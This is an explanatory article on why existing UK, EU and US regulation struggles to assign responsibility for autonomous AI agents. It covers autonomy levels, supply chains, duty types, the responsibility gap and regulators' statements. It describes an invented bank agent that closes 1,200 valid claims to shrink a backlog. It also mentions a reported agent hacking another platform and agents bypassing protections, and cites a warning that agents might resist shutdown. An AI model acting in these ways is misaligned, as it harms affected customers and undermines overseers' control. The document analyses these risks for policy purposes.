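# Why existing regulation struggles with AI agents that act without direct human control

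## What AI agents are and what regulation assumes about their users

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, chooses the steps towards it and carries them out through software tools, with little or no human approval along the way. Firms already use agents to process insurance claims, sort customer queries and file expenses. Much of this work is regulated, and most regulation holds a firm and its staff responsible on the assumption that they understand and control the tools they use. That assumption is harder to justify for agents, because an agent chooses its own steps and the companies that built the model, the product and the tools behind it hold much of the knowledge about how it behaves. Lawyers, regulators and engineers in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States disagree about whether existing law is adequate, whether suppliers need duties of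 their own, and how far to limit what agents may do.

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of AI agents. Existing laws mostly cover agents under broader terms such as "AI system". The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. Its foresight paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which does not set policy, gives a working definition of agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments". It reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several agents working together. Many writers use the two terms loosely, and even a single agent with access to a payment system raises the legal questions.

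*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents as systems that run for long periods, act on their own, pursue goals and work in open environments alongside people and other software. Earlier systems had some of these properties, but today's agents combine all four in one general-purpose system, which a bank, a retailer or a hospital can each adapt to its own work.

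### How an agent works

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words should come next. By itself, a model only takes in text and produces text. If someone asks it to cancel a hotel booking, it can describe how to cancel but can't cancel the booking itself. To turn the model into an agent, engineers add software, called scaffolding, that carries information between the model and other programs.

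DRCF says the resulting system has three capabilities. Planning means working out what the user wants and breaking it into smaller tasks. Tool use means operating other software, such as a database, a web browser or a payment service. Memory records past interactions, the agent's actions and their results.

These parts run in a loop. The scaffolding gives the model the user's goal, a list of the available tools and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever built or configured the agent. The model produces a next step, such as a request to look up an account. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result, and the model uses it to produce another step. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal, runs into a limit or stops to consult a person. Osmond and Jego think this loop and access to tools are what make a system an agent. On their account,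 a very advanced model that only writes single replies has no agency, while an older, smaller one that runs in a loop and can alter a database has a great deal. If they are right, knowing how good an agent's model is isn't enough to judge what the agent might do.

The people who configure an agent set permissions that determine which data it can read, which tools it can use, how much it can spend and which actions need a person's approval. For example, an agent might have to stop whenever a step requires payment details. Within those limits, nobody specifies the steps in advance, and the same instruction can lead to different steps on different days.

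Users still choose an AI agent's goal but leave it to choose the means. This distinction comes from *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), which sets three conditions for "functional agency". A system must generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat does not meet them, because its designers fixed its response to each temperature in advance. A system that meets all three has autonomy over means, which is weaker than the power to set its own ends. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to law, where the user keeps "goal autonomy" and grants the agent "solution autonomy".

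With ordinary automation, a firm chooses both the purpose and the process, so any fault in the process is clearly the firm's own. When a firm uses an agent, it chooses the purpose, the permissions and the product, but leaves the agent to work out the process. How much the agent can choose depends on the wording of the instruction. "Refund this customer £40" leaves it almost no choice, while "reduce complaints" allows both good and terrible methods.

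### An invented example: the bank's dispute agent

In an invented case, a bank uses an agent to settle card disputes, in which customers say that a payment was fraudulent or mistaken. The agent may pay refunds of up to £500 without approval. It runs on a language model from one company, inside a dispute-handling product from a second, and relies on an identity check from a third. A manager tells the agent to cut the backlog. Over one weekend, the agent wrongly closes 1,200 claims.

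The bank wanted to cut the backlog, and the agent found a way to do so by closing valid claims. The £500 limit did not prevent this, because it guards against paying out too much, and closing a claim pays out nothing.

Real deployments come close to this. DRCF reports that the insurer Allianz has launched a system of seven specialised agents that gather evidence and work together on a single claim for spoiled food. It also describes a hypothetical retailer whose assistant issues refunds within preset spending limits and is connected to payment processors, credit reference agencies and couriers.

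### Degrees of autonomy

Agents differ in how much they do before a person steps in. DRCF's foresight paper sets out five levels, which the table applies to the invented bank.

| Level | What the system does | In the bank's dispute team |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Does only what the user asks at that moment, with no initiative, memory or outside action | Summarises a dispute file |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools and proposes the next move, leaving the user to carry it out | Drafts a decision for a member of staff to send |
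| Operator | Handles a bounded workflow from start to finish once authorised, copes with routine exceptions and reports back | Settles disputes and pays refunds of up to £500 |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, but needs approval for high-impact decisions | Spots a new pattern of fraud and reorganises the queue around it |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps under a budget limit and a kill switch | Runs the whole dispute operation |

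The bank's agent is an operator. In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and called the two levels above them largely theoretical, but the technology was changing quickly. By 30 October, when the forum published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), its members were preparing for wider use of personal agents, which act for individual consumers.

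The names of the levels can mislead because different scales use the same name for different roles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which DRCF cites, names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its "operator" is a person in full charge of the work, whereas DRCF's is a machine that has taken over a workflow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of competing definitions, includes another scale on which the AI is the collaborator at level three, while Feng and colleagues have the user as collaborator at level two. A contract or rule that refers to "level three" therefore needs to name the scale it uses.

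Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, and this point matters more than the labels. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only operate a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unwatched, though it can do little damage. Someone therefore chooses the level of autonomy. *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), points out that this may be the company that built the agent, the company that deployed it or the end user. At the bank, the product's maker might decide whether to include an approval step, and the bank might set the threshold for it.

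Osmond and Jego object to the idea of a scale. In their view, a system becomes autonomous when its structure changes from a single pass through a model to a loop with tools, so designers do not increase autonomy by degrees. They warn that a rule reserving the term "agentic" for levels four and five would exempt simpler agents that already plan and act. The warning is sound for legal thresholds, since the invented bank's agent is only at the third of DRCF's levels and 1,200 customers still lost their claims. It is a weaker objection to using the levels to describe how often people intervene, because that does vary by degrees among systems that all run in a loop. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that borrows from UK law on self-driving vehicles, uses its own scale to assign legal responsibility, shifting it from the user towards the developer as the user's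 control shrinks.

### The companies behind an agent

Other companies made the bank's agent, as they do for most firms that use one. The developer trains the underlying model. An integrator turns the model into a product for a particular use, as the second company did with dispute handling. Tool suppliers, such as the company behind the identity check, provide services that the agent calls on, and cloud companies provide the computers. Together these businesses form the AI supply chain. The user firm, here the bank, uses the agent and answers to a regulator for the activity. Affected persons, here the cardholders, bear the effects of the agent's actions without taking part in them.

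Under the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the developer is the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, the integrator is usually the "provider" of an AI system, and the user firm is the "deployer". UK regulators often call the user firm the "deployer" too, but Reed and colleagues use the word for the integrator, so it can refer to either party to a contract.

One company can fill several roles, as when a developer sells a finished agent directly. A chain may also contain several integrators, working in sequence or side by side. Osmond and Jego describe a firm that takes a freely available model, wraps it in a loop and connects it to a live database. This firm is both the integrator and the user firm, and its system can do far more than what the developer released.

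### Outcome, care and process duties

How much an agent's independence matters in law depends on the kind of duty the firm owes. A firm breaches an outcome duty if it fails to achieve the required result, whatever the reason. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which the UK keeps its own version, is a clear example. Whatever its intentions, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must handle that data lawfully and fairly, and must be able to show that it has done so.

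A duty of care requires reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, platforms must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and take proportionate measures to reduce it. A platform that does this properly can still host something illegal without being in breach. Negligence law applies a similar idea. Interface explains that courts compare the defendant with a reasonably prudent person in similar circumstances and consider whether that person could have anticipated that type of harm. This test depends mostly on foreseeability, which is harder to judge when software behaves unpredictably.

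Process duties require set steps, such as testing, documentation or logging. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk systems, but it also requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model and to give information to the integrators who build on it. An inspector can check whether a company took the required steps without judging the quality of its decisions. Reed and colleagues observe that the safety benefit then depends on how well legislators chose the steps.

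Suppose the invented bank owed one duty of each kind when handling card disputes. Under a duty to resolve valid claims correctly, it has failed 1,200 times, whatever the agent's role. Under a duty of care, it is responsible for the weekend's closures only if it should have foreseen that an order to cut the backlog might lead to closures like these, and neglected a sensible precaution such as a daily cap. Under a duty to test the agent and keep logs, a bank with complete records has complied even though its customers are no better off.

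Real statutes mix the three kinds of duty. Despite its checklists, the AI Act also expects user firms to assign human oversight to staff with appropriate competence. Human oversight means monitoring by people who can correct or stop the system. The competence required depends on the system, so this is closer to a duty of care. Outcome duties also become less strict when applied. Reed and colleagues argue that once a regulator publishes guidance and treats firms that follow it more gently, the standard in practice drops to something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty.

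### What the duties take for granted

Reed and colleagues, whose research received funding from Microsoft, examined UK rules on online content, data protection and financial services, along with the EU AI Act. They identify the same three assumptions underlying all four.

One assumption in existing regulation is that a firm can assess and control the risks of its own activities, including risks from technology it buys. For example, a bank that installs new dispute software should be able to find out where the software fails and guard against those failures. Duties of care depend most on this assumption, because nobody can take reasonable steps against a danger they have no way of detecting.

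Regulation also assumes that people make the decisions and carry them out. A statute can therefore require "reasonable care" without defining it, because a judge or an experienced colleague can recognise competent human work. A judge cannot imagine being a language model in the way they can imagine being a clerk who closed a claim. UK financial regulation ties responsibility to individuals through its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes certain staff personally answerable for failures in their area.

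Finally, the rules assume that the firm can explain a failure afterwards, so that the regulator can judge the firm and prevent a repeat. The clerk can explain why they closed the claim, but a model's explanation may not match what led it to close the claim.

The assumptions matter together because responsibility normally presupposes that the same person or firm had both knowledge and control. When harm occurs and no one had both, lawyers call it an accountability gap. The invented weekend might be one. The developer may have known that its model tends to take instructions too literally, but it did not know that a bank would use the model on a backlog. The bank gave the instruction and could have withdrawn it, but may not have known about the tendency.

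DRCF's member regulators take a firmer line, saying that an agent's autonomy does not diminish an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law. Reed and colleagues also want the firm using the agent to remain the main responsible party, so the disagreement is only about whether a firm in the bank's position can do what the rules expect of it. The rules' assumptions were never wholly true, even before agents. Banks have long run bought-in software whose inner workings none of their staff could examine, and employees sometimes misremember or conceal their reasons. Anyone who wants new rules has to show that agents make these assumptions considerably less accurate than they already were.

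## The case that autonomy separates responsibility from control

Reed and colleagues argue that agents do make those assumptions much less accurate. They start from the claim in Fraser and Suzor's *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) that accountability is coherent only when the responsible person or firm knows about a risk and can control it at the same time. In the invented bank example, the developer may have known about the risk and the bank had control over it, but neither company had both knowledge and control.

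An agent weakens both conditions. The user firm finds it harder to foresee what will go wrong because nobody has specified the steps, and harder to step in because the agent carries out its decisions instead of recommending them to staff. Reed and colleagues accept that regulators can still hold firms responsible, but argue that basing this responsibility on people's ability to foresee and control the risks "may become increasingly unworkable". They cite the Mills Review, a 2026 report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which describes a potential gap between the outcomes of AI decisions and the regulator's ability to identify who was in fact responsible.

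### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) made the philosophical version of this argument in *The responsibility gap*, which held that people can justly be held responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

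Matthias thought learning machines break this arrangement. One example is a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses those records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say the algorithm was sound and the vehicle relied on experience it gathered only after landing. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions nobody has enough control to take responsibility, and called these cases the responsibility gap. Society could give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

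Matthias attributed the responsibility gap to machines that keep learning while in use. An agent can create the same gap without such learning, because its maker cannot describe in a manual how it will behave. The company behind the bank's dispute product can list the tools the agent may call and its spending limits, but not what the agent will do when a manager tells it to cut the backlog.

In another of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular delay, but Matthias conceded that it might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. That concession matters to later debate because it shifts attention from the machine's bad decision to a person's earlier decision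 to sell or use it, and people make that decision knowing there are risks.

### Errors that a careful user cannot foresee

A court applying negligence law will not blame someone for an accident that more care could not have prevented. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) applied this principle to professionals who take advice from AI. Some AI does what people can already do. If a car's vision system mistakes a bus for open road, for example, anyone watching can see the error. Other systems are valuable because they find patterns that people can't, so their users have no good basis for disagreeing with them.

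A doctor's software may report a rare disease that the doctor had not considered. The doctor may be certain that the software is wrong and be mistaken, or may trust it and harm the patient. Often the error becomes apparent only after the harm. Selbst argues that whether the doctor acted reasonably then depends on the earlier decision to use the software at all. If that decision was reasonable, blaming the doctor for missing an error that no human could detect "turns negligence into strict liability", meaning liability without fault. If courts refuse to do that, the patient recovers nothing from the doctor. The law has always tolerated some accidents that are nobody's fault, but Selbst fears that with AI they would become the norm, even if AI reduced the total number of injuries.

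Making AI systems interpretable solves part of the problem. Selbst describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned that patients with asthma faced a lower risk. The pattern was real, probably because asthma patients reported symptoms earlier and received emergency treatment, but it made no sense as medical guidance. The researchers noticed it because they had built the model to be interpretable. Selbst points out that if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, doctors would not have known whether to believe it.

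Selbst was writing about tools that advise a person. The argument is stronger for agents, which make individual decisions without that person. However, the bank's agent made simple mistakes. Any experienced clerk who opened one of the 1,200 files would have seen that the claim was valid. The bank missed the errors because nobody opened the files, which is more a failure of supervision than a limit on human understanding.

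### How precisely a firm must foresee the harm

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how courts describe it. Nobody at the bank could have predicted which claims the agent would close, or through what steps, but almost anyone could have expected a system for settling disputes to settle some of them wrongly.

Selbst illustrates the distinction with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It made a move so strange that one expert took it for a mistake, but it was still playing Go. A program that called in a bomb threat to avoid losing would be unpredictable in a different sense. Selbst thought the general category of harm would stay foreseeable as long as each AI system served a single purpose, but might stop being foreseeable as systems became more multifunctional and autonomous. General-purpose agents have brought that condition much closer. Reed and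 colleagues cite a newspaper report from July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform by itself, which is more like the bomb threat than the strange move. Selbst also noted that once users know a system could do almost anything, courts may treat a wider range of harms as foreseeable, so greater autonomy could help either side in a lawsuit.

Later writers disagree on this point. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* attributes many of the hard problems in this area to a "foreseeability gap", because tort law's categories depend on foreseeability and AI makes errors that nobody could foresee. Abungu (2026), writing about autonomous agents and American negligence law, thinks courts would misallocate responsibility if they excused a developer merely because the causal pathway was novel or obscure. Abungu wants courts to decide whether a duty exists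 using clear categories that favour the injured person. To keep liability from spreading too far, courts would then examine in detail whether the defendant breached the duty and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the harm.

Fraser and Suzor, whose premise Reed and colleagues rely on, are more hopeful about fault. They argue that the difficulties shrink if lawyers stop looking for a specific faulty output with a discrete technical cause and look at the conditions that made harm likely, including how the system was used and the organisation around it. In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser applies this to "companion" chatbots whose users came to harm. Nobody controls a chatbot's outputs as directly as a carmaker controls an airbag, but companies marketed some of these products to people with mental ill-health, made them available to children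 and offered cruel or possessive personas. Fraser thinks the dangers were not hard to see.

The same reasoning counts against the bank, which gave an agent a target for shrinking a queue, let it close claims without approval and left it running over a weekend. The bank controlled the whole arrangement and did not need special knowledge of language models to recognise that it was risky. Fraser's approach therefore closes much of the gap in this example. The approach closes less of the gap when the danger comes from a weakness that only a supplier knows about, or from an interaction between components that looked safe separately.

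### How risk management fails at the bank

Regulators expect a firm to have a system for managing risk, but seldom expect it to predict each error. In the regimes that Reed and colleagues studied, managing risk means identifying risks, putting safeguards in place, monitoring for failures and correcting what goes wrong.

The bank's first difficulty is listing the risks. Its staff know the dangers of dispute handling from years of human mistakes, such as paying fraudsters, leaking personal data and missing deadlines. They might not think to include the risk that an AI agent closes valid claims because doing so shortens the queue, since few clerks would do this on the scale an AI agent could. The developer knows more about how the model behaves but nothing about the bank's backlog, and suppliers do not always pass on what they know.

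The safeguards reflect the list. Reed and colleagues say that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough and that firms have to restrict its scope by technical means. The bank's £500 refund limit was one such restriction, but it did nothing to limit closures. They also say that devising safeguards is largely "informed guesswork" when a firm knows neither the nature of a risk nor the context in which it will appear. That overstates the bank's difficulty, because a daily cap on closures, or a rule that staff must approve them, would have worked whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour. Crude limits like these need little foresight, though each one sacrifices some of the speed the bank wanted from the agent.

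Monitoring then has to detect the failure while the agent is working. The 1,200 closures over a 48-hour weekend average 25 an hour, which a few people could have sampled. But the manager's screen mainly shows the size of the backlog, which is falling, as the manager asked. Each file may also contain a plausible reason for the closure. Monitoring works only if someone has already thought to look for wrongful closures, so a risk missing from the original list is missed here too.

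Correction is the hardest part. On Monday the bank can suspend the agent, reopen the claims and apologise, but to prevent a repeat it needs to know the cause. Perhaps the agent took the instruction too literally, misread a rule about time limits, or treated an error from the identity check as proof of fraud. Each of these would need a different repair. If the bank asks the agent, the model will produce a plausible explanation, but Reed and colleagues stress that it need not be true. They add that an agent's responses cannot be reproduced exactly, so one breach is little guide to whether the same service, or a similar one at another bank, will fail in the same way.

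The bank does have a log of the agent's requests to other software, which is a fuller record of actions than most clerks leave. It can also run the agent hundreds of times on copies of the same claims, changing one thing at a time and counting the wrongful closures. This would establish how often the failure occurs under test conditions, but not why. A manager's next instruction may also create conditions that nobody tested.

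### Why a firm may prefer not to look

Close monitoring increases the bank's legal exposure. Suppose it checks a sample of files on Saturday evening and finds ten wrongful closures. It can no longer plead ignorance, and anything the agent does on Sunday happens with the bank's knowledge. A bank that checked nothing could plead ignorance until Monday, when it and its customers would find out.

Reed and colleagues argue that regulation can discourage better risk management, because a firm that monitors its agents minimally can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors them rigorously loses that claim and takes on duties to intervene. A firm is worst off if it learns of a problem too late to prevent the harm but early enough to prove its own responsibility. Other regulators can also use evidence gathered for one regulator. If checks required by the FCA showed that a firm's agent was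 biased, the same finding could support action for breaches of financial rules, the GDPR and the EU AI Act at once.

A bank's incentive to avoid knowing what its agent does depends on the duty. Under an outcome duty, the bank gains little from ignorance, because wrongly closing the claims breaches the duty whether or not anyone was watching. The GDPR also requires organisations to demonstrate their compliance, which is difficult without records. Under a duty of care, knowledge matters more, but a court can still ask what checks a reasonable bank would have made. Early detection also saves money, since a bank that stops after ten bad closures has far fewer customers to compensate than one that stops after 1,200. The UK's data protection regulator has also said it will consider self-reporting when deciding how to respond to a breach. Reed and colleagues have identified a real incentive, but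 they infer its effect from the rules and do not document firms cutting back their monitoring because of it.

### Problems of delegation

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) approaches the same difficulty through economics and the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. In both fields, the person who delegates is the principal and the person who does the work is the agent. The principal is at risk because the agent usually knows more about the work and may want different things. Kolt gives the example of a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 to invest and asks it to earn $1 million within months by selling things online. The instruction doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to find customers.

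Kolt identifies four problems that AI agents share with human ones, and the bank could meet all of them:

- **Information.** The bank cannot easily tell beforehand whether a general-purpose agent is good at disputes, or afterwards whether it decided them well.
- **Authority.** "Cut the backlog" does not settle which methods are acceptable. The common law requires a human agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants and sometimes to ask.
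- **Loyalty.** A human agent must put the principal's interests first. An AI agent may have no interests of its own, but it can still serve someone else's, for instance by using confidential data to train new models for the company that made it.
- **Delegation.** An AI agent can pass work to other agents that the bank did not choose. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency.

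These problems are old, and so are firms' remedies for them. Kolt's main contribution is to explain why the remedies work badly on software. Employers offer bonuses and threaten dismissal because people care about money and their jobs, but Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Incentives may also miss the cause of the harm. A disloyal chief executive lacks the right motivation, but an AI agent that fails at an unfamiliar task often lacks competence, which a bonus can't supply. Engineers might give agents something of their own to gain or lose, but Kolt warns that an agent that valued its own money would have conflicts of interest with its user, and an agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

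Agents are also hard to monitor because they can work at a speed and scale that make human monitoring expensive. A firm could use other AI agents to monitor them, but those agents could fail in the same ways. Kolt adds that monitoring identifies problems but does not by itself prevent or punish them.

Kolt's point about punishment has a limit, because a fine still hurts the bank and its managers still care about their careers. But the bank loses a way to pass that pressure down to whoever does the work. Fear of dismissal discourages fifty clerks from making bad closures that no manager would ever see. When an agent does the work, the bank has to build that restraint into the system in advance, which again requires it to foresee what could go wrong.

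### The comparison with employees and machines

Firms have long been responsible for staff they could not fully predict and for machines that broke down. If a bank is responsible for a reckless clerk, it is hard to see why the bank should be less responsible when it replaces the clerk with software. Selbst doubts that negligence law can deal with AI, but still warns against letting professionals escape their duties "by buying a fancier computer".

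Reed and colleagues reply that responsibility for agents and machines was never absolute, and depends on what the firm could foresee and the precautions it took. This understates employers' existing liability. Under English and American law, an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it selected, trained and supervised them carefully. This separates responsibility from control in one of the most common relationships in business. So the law has no general rule that people answer only for what they could control.

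Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI agents, however. It requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and the law firm Ashurst, discussing a January 2026 statement on AI liability from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, notes that AI has no separate legal personality. The standard American summary of agency law similarly requires an agent to be a person or body that can hold rights and owe obligations. A court therefore cannot find the dispute agent negligent and hold the bank liable for that negligence. It must find fault in the bank's own conduct or apply a rule that makes the bank liable for the result.

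The comparison with machines has a different weakness, which is that a machine is faulty when it departs from its specification, but an agent that picks a bad method may be working as its makers designed it to. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would keep the ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings for cases where a person uses an agent purely as a tool. Yao treats collaborative planning and "autonomous drift" as separate types of case, because the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it.

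Reed and colleagues also argue that agents are less predictable than staff, because an agent imitates causal reasoning and may confuse correlation with causation. For instance, the bank's agent might treat a missing phone number as a reason to reject a claim because staff had rejected many claims without one. An agent from an outside supplier may also take risks that the bank would not accept, and the bank may struggle to detect or correct the difference. Using many copies of one agent adds to the problem, because they may all make the same mistake until somebody stops them, whereas clerks make different mistakes and notice one another's.

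These differences are good reasons to supervise agents differently from staff, but weak reasons to hold the user firm less responsible, because the bank chose the agent and benefits from the savings, while the cardholders had no say. Reed and colleagues largely agree. They write that firms accept the risk that an employee "might go rogue" and will have to accept the same risk from autonomous AI. For duties of reasonable care and similar duties, they suggest requiring an agent to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already takes this approach and calls for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. No competent clerk would close 1,200 valid claims to shorten a queue, so the invented bank would fail such a test without anyone having to prove what it foresaw.

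Reed and colleagues conclude that the basic tools of regulation remain appropriate: required outcomes, official guidance and risk management within firms. The phrase "accountability gap" makes their position sound further than it is from that of regulators who insist that firms stay responsible. They object that the bank would carry all the regulatory risk while other companies in the AI supply chain hold part of the knowledge it needs. Penalising the bank may be justified, but it cannot give the bank that knowledge before the next weekend.

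## The case that existing law already holds firms responsible

UK regulators see a smaller problem because the bank chose to let an agent settle disputes, so it is responsible for the 1,200 closures just as it would be if its clerks had made them. How much the bank could have predicted may affect the penalty, but it still owes those customers a proper decision.

The four members of DRCF set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents in their joint statement of 30 October 2026. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers, describing what they expect of firms bringing such agents to market (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes DRCF's complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

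The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, had been blunter on 8 October, when its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about cases in which agents bypassed protections or reached outside systems. In November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) applied existing data protection law to agents that plan and buy advertising.

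The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)'s *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's conduct just as they are for a member of staff's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A breach can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover. SCL's *When AI Acts* explains that a firm's contract may require its supplier to share the cost of a failure, but the firm still answers to the regulator.

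In financial services, the FCA says it does not plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on existing frameworks, which it describes as focused on outcomes. It has since published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for agents addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2025), also argues against introducing new rules or guidance prematurely. Its members have an obvious interest in light rules, but they are also the firms that would carry the responsibility. Some of them are doing something close to what the invented bank does. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that NatWest was testing agents that investigate and analyse complaints.

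### Why an outcome duty needs no foresight

An investigator can establish a breach of an outcome duty by comparing what happened with what should have happened, without considering anyone's state of mind. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 impose a duty of this kind that would cover many of the bank's disputes. A bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment, with a narrow exception where it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud. A customer who reports a stolen card on Friday should therefore have the money back by the end of Monday. If the agent closes the claim on Saturday and nobody reopens it, the bank is in breach on Tuesday morning, whatever led the agent to close it, and the customer can prove the breach without an expert on language models.

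Data protection law reaches a similar result less directly. Its main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Reed and colleagues argue that a firm cannot escape these duties by saying its agent made those decisions, because choosing a system that can make them is itself a decision about how to use the data. Everything the agent then does with the data follows from the firm's decision, so the firm cannot blame the agent as a separate decision-maker.

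Outcome duties also give firms a reason to guard against dangers they can't foresee. Under a duty of care, a bank has little legal reason to spend money preventing a failure that no reasonable person would have expected. If it must put right every wrongful account closure, a daily cap on closures is worth having whenever it costs less than the mistakes it prevents, whether they come from an odd reading of an instruction or a fault in the identity check. This is the best answer to the argument that it makes no sense to hold firms responsible for what they couldn't foresee. The law can make the firm that chose to take the risk pay for unexpected failures, and let it decide how much to spend on preventing them.

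### How "the system did it" has fared as a defence

In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. Officials then recovered money from families, many of whom suffered lasting harm. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that it had not discriminated, because no human had personally decided to do so and the problem lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, reasoning that an organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

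The scoring system picked out applications for officials, who examined them and stopped the payments, so it was not an agent. The Dutch authority based responsibility on the choice to deploy the system. That reasoning applies just as well to a firm whose agent closes claims without human review, even though the firm could more truthfully say that no human made the decision.

The data protection decisions against Clearview AI are weaker evidence than they first appear. Clearview, an American company, built a facial recognition database by automatically copying more than three billion images from the internet. Regulators in France, the UK, Italy and Greece acted against it, and Reed and colleagues interpret these decisions as refusing to attribute the copying to the algorithm. But Clearview's main defence was that European law did not apply to it. It also designed and ran the copying software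 itself, so it had knowledge and control that a firm using someone else's agent may lack.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT. Reed and colleagues attribute the ban to ChatGPT autonomously including personal data in its answers without a legal ground. The regulator also objected to how OpenAI had gathered its training data and to the lack of age checks, both of which were OpenAI's own choices. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after making changes. The ban is good evidence that a regulator can act quickly against a developer, but weak evidence of how one would treat a firm that uses an AI system and pleads ignorance of what it did.

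In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, and it said that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

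*Moffatt* is now routinely cited for the idea that companies are responsible for their AI, but its legal basis is narrower. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which required it to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A better-prepared company could have described its testing and error rate, and might have won. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts. Two of the four organisations tried to avoid liability by attributing the harm to the machine's decision. Both lost, but neither case tested whether a firm is liable when it has taken reasonable care and its agent still behaves unexpectedly.

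### Contract, agency and negligence

A customer who wants compensation, rather than a fine that goes to the state, has to use private law. Contract is often the simplest route, because many contractual promises are strict. A company that promised a refund and didn't pay it is in breach however hard it tried. Companies have also long been able to bind themselves through machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver entered a car park past a ticket machine, and nobody on the owner's side knew he was there. Lord Denning, in the English Court of Appeal, held that the owner made an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and that the driver accepted it by driving in.

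The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote a more general rule into its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 for states to enact if they wish. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. As Reed and colleagues note, it makes an exception for actions the user never expected, which do not bind the user if the other side knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. If a retailer's agent sells a £900 laptop for £850, the sale stands, but if it sells the laptop for £9, the buyer probably cannot hold the retailer to the price.

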